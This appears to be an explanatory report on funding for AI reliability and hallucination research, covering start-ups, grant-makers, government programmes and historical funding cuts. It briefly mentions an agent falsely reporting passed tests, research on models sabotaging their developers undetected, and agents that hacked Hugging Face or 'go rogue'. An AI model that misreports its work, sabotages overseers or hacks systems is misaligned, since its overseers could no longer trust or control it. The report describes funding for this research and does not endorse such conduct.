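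How well a problem is defined affects what start-ups choose to build. The start-up Probably began with questions about datasets because its software needs a known right answer to check against, which an open-ended essay doesn't have. Vectara's free detector compares a text with its source, the best-defined of the detection tasks. Investors in these companies are therefore funding the parts of the problem that are easiest to check.

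The companies don't publish how they divide their funding between research and products. Resect plans to spend its funding on research and development, marketing and hiring, while Scaled Cognition plans to use its funding to expand its research team and speed up product development. Even if half of the $36.3 million that the three answer-checking companies raised went to research, that would be about $18 million over nearly two years. The four funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* expected to give almost a hundred times that amount in 2026 alone.

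Customers' losses explain the sales pitches better than benchmarks do. Scaled Cognition and Pramaana both sell to finance and health care, where one wrong figure can be expensive, and Probably hopes to expand into accounting and medicine. Roth gives the example of a model that gets one digit of a prescription wrong. PYMNTS reports that a federal judge in Wyoming threatened to sanction lawyers over invented cases. Still, nobody has published the total cost of hallucinations to businesses. Cleanlab's sale also shows that a supplier may stop focusing on a reliability problem even when it remains serious for customers.

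Whether a company pays for hallucination detection probably depends on both how much errors cost it and how clearly it can define them. A bank knows what a wrong account balance costs and can look up the correct one, so it can tell whether a detector is worth its price. A company whose chatbot gives slightly misleading advice may lose more in total without knowing it.

Investors may also hold back because they expect model makers to solve the problem themselves. Detectors become less useful as models make fewer errors. The changes at Cleanlab and Patronus fit this explanation, since a company that helps developers train better models benefits when those models improve. But neither company gave this as its reason for changing direction, and Khosla backed Scaled Cognition even though it competes directly with the model makers.

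Peter Elias, the founder of Probably, argues that large AI companies have little reason to build a tool like his because they earn money each time a user has to correct a model. The Next Web calls this contestable, since those companies spend heavily on reducing hallucinations. A developer that charges by use earns more when a customer has to try again, but it risks losing that customer to a more accurate rival.

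The sums are also hard to interpret because companies and journalists use "hallucination" to mean much more than false statements. SiliconANGLE's account of AIMon lists data leaks, bias and susceptibility to hidden instructions as forms of hallucination. Hirundo sells one technique as a remedy for hallucinations, bias, leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules. Some of the funding raised to address hallucinations therefore pays for security and privacy features.

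Spending on detection is also hard to separate when it is part of a broader product. Galileo offers more than 20 measures of AI quality, and hallucination detection is only one of them, according to Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo*. A strict count of funding, limited to AIMon, Probably and Resect, comes to $36 million. A generous count comes to about $343 million, more than nine times as much. It includes all six companies in the table, everything Galileo and Cleanlab raised, the $20 million Patronus raised before its latest round, and the $53.5 million Vectara had raised by mid-2024. Much of the difference paid for products that also do other things.

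## What foundations and governments fund

Foundations and governments can pay for reliability research that no customer would buy, and foundations have much more to give than they did two years ago. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grant-maker Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who work on them), then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

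### The main grant-makers

The table covers only AI safety grants. An outside estimate of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total, about $400 million, is the sum of published grants from two of its funds, but the organisation's own figure is probably more accurate.

| Grant-maker | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Its own forecast |
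| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | First-half growth of a running total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Guess at AI safety's share of $1bn for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Its job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Midpoint of a planned $20–40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Outside estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Initial plan |

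Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total. The rows may overlap, because Longview mainly advises wealthy donors and some grant-makers fund other grant-makers. The OpenAI Foundation's work on "AI resilience" also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of its $250 million would pay for research on models.

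A single grant can cover several years of work. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Redwood and Epoch grants come to about $58 million a year, less than half their combined total. Other funders make much smaller grants. The funding platform Manifund made 234 in 2025, worth about $6 million in total, or roughly $26,000 each.

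The boom also makes research more expensive. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to ask for more money for compute and for salaries that can attract scarce researchers. If a laboratory's cost per researcher rose from $250,000 to $400,000 a year, it would need 60% more money to keep the same staff, so tripling grants may not triple the amount of research.

### What governments pay for

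Britain has the largest government programme devoted to AI safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new institute a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) stressed national security and protection from crime.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not give the number of years the money will cover. The money is part of a package of about £600 million that CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes as largely directed at health and security threats. The Budget also includes £40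 million for a unit to investigate agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

Everyday errors receive much less attention. The closest funding is a £60 million scheme to buy research for health and care and for "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". Some of that could pay for a system that checks a model's summary of a patient's notes, but the HM Treasury announcement doesn't divide the sum between the two purposes.

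The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international group of funders. Its individual grants can be small. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that each receive $165,000 for one year, plus compute and expert support, with a possible second year. One of them, led by Linglong Kong, will examine whether corrective training can reliably fix bad behaviour that appears after a model's release. Strauss and colleagues found that companies were neglecting this question.

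Another, led by Bei Jiang, concerns failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails once in a million answers, a test of 10,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of including a failure. A perfect result is also less reassuring than it looks. When a test of *n* independent answers finds no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is:

failure rate < 3 ÷ *n* (approximately)

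A tester would need about three million flawless answers to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models. These tools could help a hospital estimate its risk from a medical chatbot and help a government assess a dangerous model.

ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mainly mathematical work on formal verification. The researchers are developing languages for expressing a model of how some part of the world behaves, a specification of what must or must not happen, and a proof that a controller meets the specification. A computer can check the proof quickly even if finding it was hard.

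For a power grid, the specification might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load. The proof then holds as long as the model of the grid is accurate. The method is much less useful for a summary of a patient's history, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of "not misleading". The programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to verify critical systems, which would make AI a tool for improving the reliability of other systems.

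American AI safety programmes have been smaller. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, ran a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with about $5 million of that coming from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, had $10 million in 2024 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Together, the two sums equal about 1% of the $3.3 billion that the federal government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025.

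Ordinary NSF grants may matter more for reliability than either programme, because researchers can use them to study calibration or statistics without describing the work as AI safety. This makes the NSF's general budget important. The White House asked Congress to cut that budget by more than half for fiscal 2026, but Congress kept most of the money.

### How funders choose

Many foundations favour neglected problems because they expect diminishing returns. If every doubling of spending on a problem brings the same amount of progress, then:

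value of an extra dollar ∝ importance of the problem ÷ money it already gets

Suppose hallucinations have an importance of 10 and companies spend $500 million a year on them, while rare failures have an importance of 2 and get $10 million. An extra million dollars is worth 0.02 units for hallucinations and 0.2 for rare failures. A foundation should fund work on rare failures, even though hallucinations matter five times as much.

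The calculation requires knowing what others spend, which AI companies do not publish. It also treats secret company research as a full substitute for public research. If only a tenth of the $500 million produces results that outsiders can use, the relevant spending on hallucinations is $50 million, and an extra $1 million is worth 0.2 units on either problem.

The judgement of individual staff strongly affects which projects get funded. Coefficient Giving says it seeks the most important and neglected problems and will turn down even good proposals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Quick decisions suit a fast-moving field, though they probably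 favour people and ideas that staff can assess easily.

Formal calls for proposals reach more people whom funders don't already know. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety across 21 research areas. Applicants first submitted 300 words, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas, including tests of whether a model could sabotage its developers undetected. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important problems.

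The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a panel of recommenders a larger role. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A panel lets several people share the judgement, but the donor still sets the fund's purpose.

Governments respond more to visible threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the £120 million pledge came after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. A dramatic incident can lead to new funding within weeks, but millions of small errors in summaries and reports rarely do, because nobody sees them together.

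### Whether funders leave hallucinations to the market

In the "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" area of its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, asked for cases in which a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. It excluded cases in which models "merely hallucinate" or make mistakes, because it expected "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers made models more capable.

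By this standard, the invented precedents in *Mata v. Avianca* would not qualify. An agent that knowingly reports that its tests passed when two failed might qualify if the researchers could show that it was pursuing a goal and had not lost track of the output. The distinction makes sense for a funder worried about AI that resists human control, but a false report can do the same damage to the person relying on it whether or not the agent was pursuing a goal.

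The exclusion applied to one of the 21 areas, though in its guidance for some others the funder also preferred research on competent misbehaviour to research on mistakes. The call still covered work that could help with hallucinations, such as probes of a model's internal activity, benchmarks for interpretability, and ways of estimating how often a model will produce a rare output. These tools are general, so a researcher who developed one to study deception might later use it to detect false statements.

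Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations required new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk. A test of whether models invent legal citations would be unlikely to meet that requirement. However, O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had also paid out $25 million to benchmark agents on consequential real-world tasks, which could reveal ordinary failures as well.

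The forecast that hallucinations would fade as models improved has been fairly accurate for short factual questions, on which newer models make fewer errors. It has been less accurate for detecting wrong answers, as Rabanser and colleagues found on open-ended agent tasks.

Companies lose customers over product errors, so it is reasonable to leave those errors to them. It is less reasonable to leave them independent tests, studies of how errors affect users, and calibration research that every developer could use, because a company may do this work for itself without publishing it. Foundations and governments have paid for some of this work, including the Stanford and Oxford research described earlier, but the current large programmes give it low priority.

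### What 53 experts would fund

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues helps check whether this order of priorities reflects more than a few funders' preferences. None of the 105 technical areas it lists is named after hallucinations. The closest are uncertainty quantification, which estimates how confident a model should be, and retrieval-augmented pre-training, which grounds a model in verified documents while it learns.

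Experts rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance in preventing severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and for tractability with an extra $10 million. Multiplying the two averages gives a score of at most 25. The researchers ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions.

| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
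| 1 | How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
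| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 |
| 66 | Retrieval-augmented pre-training | 2.60 (5) | 3.75 (4) | 9.75 |

Four experts' ratings determined where uncertainty quantification ranked. If one of them had rated it one point higher on both questions, its averages would have been 4.00 and its score 16, enough to tie for 19th. If one had rated it a point lower on both, it would have ranked 50th. The survey is evidence that these four experts saw some value in the area, but not that experts in general prefer 34 others.

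The choice of experts adds another problem. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers the survey used as examples of each area, and asked them to rate the areas they knew. About one in ten of the 515 people invited took part. Someone who has spent years on a problem may well rate it as important, and the researchers could not check for this because the responses were anonymous. Every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy received too few ratings to be scored.

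The definition of importance also puts research on everyday reliability at a disadvantage. An expert could think that better confidence estimates would save businesses a great deal of money and still doubt that they would prevent a disaster. The definition doesn't say whether the 100 deaths or $10 billion must come from a single event, so a rater who added up misdiagnoses across thousands of hospitals might score uncertainty quantification much higher than one who pictured a single catastrophe.

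The results with more raters are more reliable. Fourteen or fifteen experts rated evaluation methods, and they agreed more than the raters of most other areas did. Several wanted AI researchers to borrow techniques from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure. That would improve tests for false statements as much as tests for dangerous abilities, so a funder worried about catastrophe could help hallucination research without intending to.

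The survey ended in March 2025, before most of the growth in grants. The $10 million that respondents were asked to consider also looks small compared with the $160 million that Resolution received. O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software. Some foundations can now afford such programmes.

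### Whether money and attention are out of step

The compiler of a 2026 database on the history of AI safety concludes that funding and research attention are systematically mismatched. The database covers 323 events, including 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million between 2005 and mid-2026. It lists $96.7 million for evaluations and only $1.04 million for interpretability, although researchers posted 657 papers on interpretability in 2025 alone. The compiler calculates that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants at the field's average rate.

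The $1.04 million figure for interpretability cannot be the full cost of the research. The database counts about 1,220 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2025, which works out to about $850 a paper, enough to pay a researcher for a few days. Nearly all of the funding must have come from other sources.

Much of the missing money probably came from AI companies, universities and general grants. The database does not break down company research budgets by topic, and it lists venture capital, including Goodfire's $50 million round, separately from grants. It lists another $326.1 million under fieldbuilding, some of which pays to train people who go on to study interpretability. If 5% of that money supported interpretability, the topic's total would rise to about $17 million and the gap would shrink from 37-fold to about twofold, while the field's average would stay the same.

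The total for evaluations, $96.7 million, also depends on how funding is categorized. About two-thirds of it is budgets for Canadian, Australian and EU government bodies, which also do other work. The British government's £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI institute is counted as fieldbuilding, although the institute is best known for testing models. Counting it under evaluations would more than double that total.

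The database also misses many grants. Coefficient Giving published 226 AI safety grants for 2025, almost three times the number in the entire database. It reports a total of $519 million for 2024 and 2025, but the database lists $177 million from it across all years. These gaps cast doubt on the further claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The government entries, many of which are multi-year budgets, total about $339 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

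Paper counts favour technical subjects, whose researchers post preprints, over policy, whose researchers often publish reports. That could explain much of the apparent excess of money in AI governance. The compiler's most relevant choice for hallucinations was to remove the "truthfulness" topic from the field's total. Nearly all of that topic's papers were about hallucination and factual accuracy, which the compiler classed as ordinary language research.

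Even with complete data, a mismatch between grants and papers would not show that funders had made a mistake. The database records 1,777 papers in 2025 on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods, but no itemised grants for the topic. Companies use these methods in their products, so they have their own reasons to pay for the work. A foundation that favours neglected topics should expect to fund those with few papers. Judging whether interpretability is underfunded would require knowing what its researchers could do with more money, which the database does not record.

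### How much of the money depends on the boom

Grants do not have to earn a return, but donors often get their wealth from the same companies that venture capitalists back. In 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, a $124 million investment led by Tallinn, with other investors including Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research is now Macroscopic Ventures. Tallinn and Moskovitz also helped finance Lightcone Commons. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

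Six of the seven grant-makers in the table therefore have some connection to wealth from AI companies. The size of that connection is uncertain, because someone who invested in 2021 may have sold shares since, and Moskovitz was already rich as a co-founder of Facebook. But a donor who owned 1% of Anthropic would have lost $5 billion on paper when some investors cut their valuation of the company by $500 billion. That loss is about five times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

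In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) wrote that the boom "seems poised to drive a surge of new philanthropy". The organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving is expanding the field partly so that other organisations will be ready to use the new money. If that money does not arrive, those organisations may have hired more staff than their funders can pay for, a danger that the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX made clear in 2022.

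Staff time rather than money is currently the main limit on Coefficient Giving's grants. A moderate fall in its donors' wealth might therefore have little immediate effect. In a long slump, however, grant-makers would have to choose between renewing old grants and starting new ones.

Companies' direct grants have been much smaller. The AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, made two rounds of grants totaling $9.2 million. Companies can give far more by offering their products. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. Providing the credits may cost the companies much less than their face value, and the lab can use them only on those companies' models.

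A funder that owns shares in an AI company could influence research without interfering in any result. It could choose topics that make the company's products more valuable, or researchers who expect it to reject critical proposals might never apply. The grants described here give only limited evidence of this. Coefficient Giving is expanding its support for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped with an independent investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The subject is awkward for the industry, but Moskovitz's known investment was in one of OpenAI's rivals.

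Some research organisations try to protect themselves by having several funders. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems robust, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and plans to double its research staff to more than 30. Its main supporters are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) argues that having a variety of funders helps the organisation stay independent and survive changes in funding.

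Having five funders protects FAR.AI if one of them changes its priorities or objects to a finding. It offers less protection against a fall in AI shares, since three of the funders have donors who invested in Anthropic and AI companies back a fourth. The fifth, the Georgetown centre, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. A government grant would depend less on share prices, but the government would have its own priorities, and in Britain those are now mainly about security.

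## What happens to reliability research when money is withdrawn

Governments have cut AI research even when no market had crashed. From the mid-1950s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for programs to translate Russian documents into English. In 1964 a committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs began to assess the results. The committee concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no foreseeable prospect of it. It published its findings in *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), better known as the ALPAC report, after the committee's initials.

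### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

The committee found no reliable way to measure translation quality, so one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment comparing human and machine translations. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the committee estimated from the results that people took twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation. It calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. For example, if a human translation costs $40 more but saves each reader $2 worth of time, the two cost the same at 20 readers.

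The committee that recommended the cut had also paid for Carroll's reliability study, which influenced evaluations of machine translation for years afterward, and it put better evaluation methods first on its list of research worth funding. The committee's own comparison of systems was not entirely fair, because it set the output of four general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration program that could translate little else.

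The report also raised fears that funders would stop supporting all research on computers and language. In response to a request prompted by those fears, Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, at four or five centres. That was more than the agencies had been spending on translation. The committee estimated their spending at $20 million over ten years, but Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer for machine translation research in the United States.

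Most American funding for machine translation research stopped for at least a decade. Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Some cuts came before the report. Georgetown University's project had received no funding since 1963, although it had already installed working systems at two nuclear research laboratories.

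Britain's Science Research Council reduced its support for AI after a review by one mathematician, James Lighthill. Brian Flowers, the council's head, had asked him to survey the field and help the council decide which requests to fund. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, points out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. According to the overview in an archived copy of Lighthill (1973), the main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Edinburgh wanted the council to buy an expensive American computer. Large-scale government funding returned only with the Alvey computing programme in 1983.

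Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the council had steered the review before he wrote it. The episode is weak evidence about reliability research, because Britain had no separate reliability programme to lose. But a funder who shared Lighthill's view would probably keep funding a team that reduces a product's errors and cut one that studies why models make them.

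### Checking the rules of expert systems

The 1980s give better evidence, because researchers had by then begun to study the reliability of AI systems as a subject in itself. An expert system applies "if–then" rules, usually collected from human specialists, to problems such as diagnosing a fault or choosing a treatment. At first developers ran a few test cases and asked a specialist to judge the answers. In 1982 a Stanford group wrote a program to check the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, traces most later checking tools to that program. They looked for four kinds of anomaly:

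- redundancy, when removing a rule changes no conclusion;
- conflict, when the rules can reach incompatible conclusions from valid facts;
- circularity, when a chain of rules leads back to its starting point;
- deficiency, when no rule covers a case that could arise.

Suppose one university rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff, another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student, and a third forbids anyone from being both. A checker can find the conflict from the rules alone, but it can't determine which rule is wrong, or whether a consistent set of rules gives good medical advice. Engineers call the first kind of check verification (whether the system meets its specification) and the second validation (whether it meets the actual need), or V&V for short. Hallucination detectors have a similar limit when they check a summary only against its source and not against the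 world.

NASA wanted expert systems for its spacecraft and control rooms. *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems* (Culbert, Riley and Savely, 1987) called the lack of established verification and validation (V&V) methods a major obstacle to wider use. To find out what developers were doing, NASA and IBM surveyed 70 people, nearly all developers and most in aerospace. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* (Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert) reports that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements to test them against. Three-quarters of the systems were less accurate than expected, yet 96% of those who gave an opinion thought their system at least as reliable as ordinary software.

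The table shows some of the work that followed. Its outcomes column draws on Preece, Preece's later review, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, and French, Culbert and Hamilton's *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*.

| Work | Who ran or paid for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CHECK, ARC and EVA tools | Lockheed, with DARPA money for an offshoot | Lockheed stopped developing EVA, and nobody was using it |
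| KB-Reducer tool | AT&T Bell Labs, Boeing | Found faults in working industrial systems |
| COVER tool | Concordia University, Bell Canada | Found faults in four real systems; became the basis of a later tool |
| Training and two pilot projects | NASA, IBM | Neither pilot reached formal testing |
| Experiment on nuclear-power systems | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the power industry's research institute | People with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults |

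The two NASA pilot projects stopped for reasons other than money. One team was building a monitor for electrical faults on the Space Shuttle, but its advisers left after six to eight months, before testing began. The other project was for a space station whose design changed before anyone could check the software. French and colleagues call the results "moderately successful at best" and blame, among other things, the lack of a process requiring developers to test.

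### After the expert-systems market fell

Companies that sold expert systems and the specialized computers that ran them got into trouble in the late 1980s. Symbolics, a leading maker of these computers, hired a chief operating officer in December 1986 who cut staff and held down research spending. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, reports that DARPA's spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, then fell 42% to $3 million in 1989–90.

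V&V research grew during the same years. A yearly workshop at the main American AI conference began in 1988 and had produced about 125 papers by 1992. O'Leary (1994), in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems*, describes an "explosion of activity" and attributes it partly to the large number of expert systems that companies had built since the mid-1980s. Some of these were used in aerospace and medicine, where failures were dangerous. NASA, DARPA and the European research programme ESPRIT funded large projects, and Japan had one too.

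Reliability research peaked after the boom that had created the need for it. Investors could abandon a technology quickly, but its users still had systems to maintain. O'Keefe and Preece found in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that, after a decade in which interest had "visibly waned", developers now generally considered validation crucial. Meanwhile, vendors had stopped using the term "expert system", and when two of them merged, their press release did not mention it. A count of research under the old name would therefore exaggerate the decline.

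Public and regulated funders supported reliability research the longest. The US Federal Highway Administration drafted a handbook, *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems*, and planned to test it in several states. *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2000) reports that a European meeting on the subject was still running in 1999.

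The field survived, but researchers were still unsure how well its methods worked. Preece could find only five studies of whether verification and validation techniques were effective. In the nuclear experiment, groups with a checking tool took 18% less time and raised half as many false alarms as groups without one. In a French study, researchers planted faults in an aerospace system, and three tools together found at least 61% of them in each version. The other studies used different systems, tools and faults, so Preece could hardly combine the results. One used a system of only 41 rules, small enough to test exhaustively. Researchers had spent nearly two decades building checkers but had seldom compared them, and buyers of hallucination detectors could make the same complaint today.

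By 2004 much of the research had moved to other kinds of AI. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes NASA's Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out a space probe's activities without help from Earth. It froze in flight because two parts of the program were each waiting for the other. The timing that caused this had never occurred in a year of testing. NASA researchers were adopting model checking, which searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Computer scientists had invented it in the 1980s for communication protocols, and chip designers used it routinely, so its funding did not depend on AI's reputation.

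Tools tied to one technology did worse. EVA, a rule checker written in Prolog, was hard to move to other programming languages, and all the rule checkers lost potential users as fewer developers wrote rules. Probes that fit only one version of a language model could become obsolete in the same way. General methods for testing software or estimating rare failures can be applied to more technologies.

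### Neural networks and patient money

Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, were also out of favour for long periods. In 1987 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets its money from governments and private donors, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto. In 2004, when most AI researchers preferred other methods, CIFAR started a programme under Hinton called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, reportedly with less than $400,000. The programme connected a small group that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to hire the field's researchers.

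The sum from CIFAR was close to what Open Philanthropy later paid Stanford each year for Percy Liang's reliability research. It was enough because a few researchers could still make progress on ordinary university computers. A narrow commercial use also helped, since LeCun had developed his networks at AT&T, which used them to read handwritten cheques.

The survival of neural network research is an example from capability research, and people tell the story because it ended well. Nobody keeps a list of the small programmes that funders supported for eight years without result. Some reliability work also survived, including a thesis that Hinton's student Radford Neal finished in 1995 on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate the uncertainty in their answers. But the neural network case shows only that a small, steady grant can preserve a group of researchers, not how a funder should choose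 the group.

### The loss of FTX's grants

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022. It pledged about $160 million to causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention. About $18.7 million went to named AI safety recipients by August, and one estimate puts the total for AI safety at about $32 million. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises.

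When FTX went bankrupt, its grantees lost payments they had planned around. Some could not safely spend the money they already had, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover recent gifts. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million grant. In 2023, FTX's administrators sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million the center had received.

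Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, invited applications from grantees who had lost money. But it was short of money itself, because its main donors' wealth came largely from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of its market value in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI and other long-term risks while it raised its standards. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from FTX and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, then $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Such grants can cover more than one year, so Redwood's spending may have fallen much less than its new income.

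The AI safety field as a whole kept growing after FTX went bankrupt. Researchers posted about 890 AI safety preprints in 2023, up from 427 in 2022, and Britain set up its AI taskforce. By luck, ChatGPT made AI safety a political subject within weeks of the bankruptcy. A similar loss of funding now would probably come from a downturn in the AI industry, when other donors would be losing money for the same reason.

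### What a fall in AI valuations would do now

Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the expert-systems boom with the current one and notes that past busts reduced research funding as well as commercial investment. How much a bust would harm reliability research would depend on who was funding it.

A withdrawal of funding would affect start-ups when they next needed to raise money. Most of the funding for start-ups working on hallucinations arrived in 2026, so a company that raised two years' worth that June could operate normally until 2028 and then find no investor. Investors backed fewer early-stage companies in past recessions, and small detection companies are the kind they would drop. Cisco or another large firm might buy a few, but even during the boom, Handshake kept only some of Cleanlab's staff when it acquired the company.

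The effect on research at AI companies would depend largely on whether customers leave along with investors. If only investors withdraw, the companies must live on their revenue while paying for chips and data centres they have already ordered. They would want every chip to earn money, and research that doesn't affect the next product would be easy to cut. Work on errors that drive customers away would be safer from cuts. If customers leave too, the companies would have idle chips that they still had to pay for. Safety researchers could use these chips at little extra cost, provided the company could still afford the researchers.

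Buyers would keep many of the AI systems they had installed, as the owners of expert systems did. A bank that relies on a model to answer customers would still need to find the model's mistakes. It might cancel an error detector to save money, or buy a better one so that it needs fewer staff to check flagged answers, but either way it would want results within months.

Foundations can delay cuts to their grants by spending a larger share of what they have left. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away $1 billion a year. If the shares halve in value and stay there, it can keep giving $1 billion a year for two years, but it will then have only $3 billion left. If it instead keeps giving a tenth of its assets each year, its grants fall to $500 million immediately.

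After a crash, governments could still pay for research and could hire researchers more cheaply, but they might also lose interest. The American cuts of 1966 and the British cuts of 1973 followed judgements that AI had disappointed, and a crash in 2027 or 2028 would encourage the same judgement. Security research would have some protection from cuts, because dangerous models would still exist after their makers' shares had fallen.

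### Whether researchers would be freed or dismissed

Some people hope that a bust would send researchers and compute to neglected problems. The best argument for this is that a bust could make research cheaper. If salaries fell by 20% and the price of compute halved, a non-profit laboratory that spends $6 million a year on salaries and $4 million on compute could do the same work for $6.8 million. It could therefore lose almost a third of its income without doing less. If its income halved, it would have to cut its work by about a quarter.

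Several past cases support this view in part. Verification and validation research expanded as the expert-systems market shrank, and the CIFAR programme achieved a lot on a small budget while neural networks were unfashionable. DARPA's shared speech tests also date from a lean period. In all these cases, though, the researchers had a funder whose money did not come from the falling market. Cheaper chips and available specialists help a neglected problem only if someone can pay the specialists.

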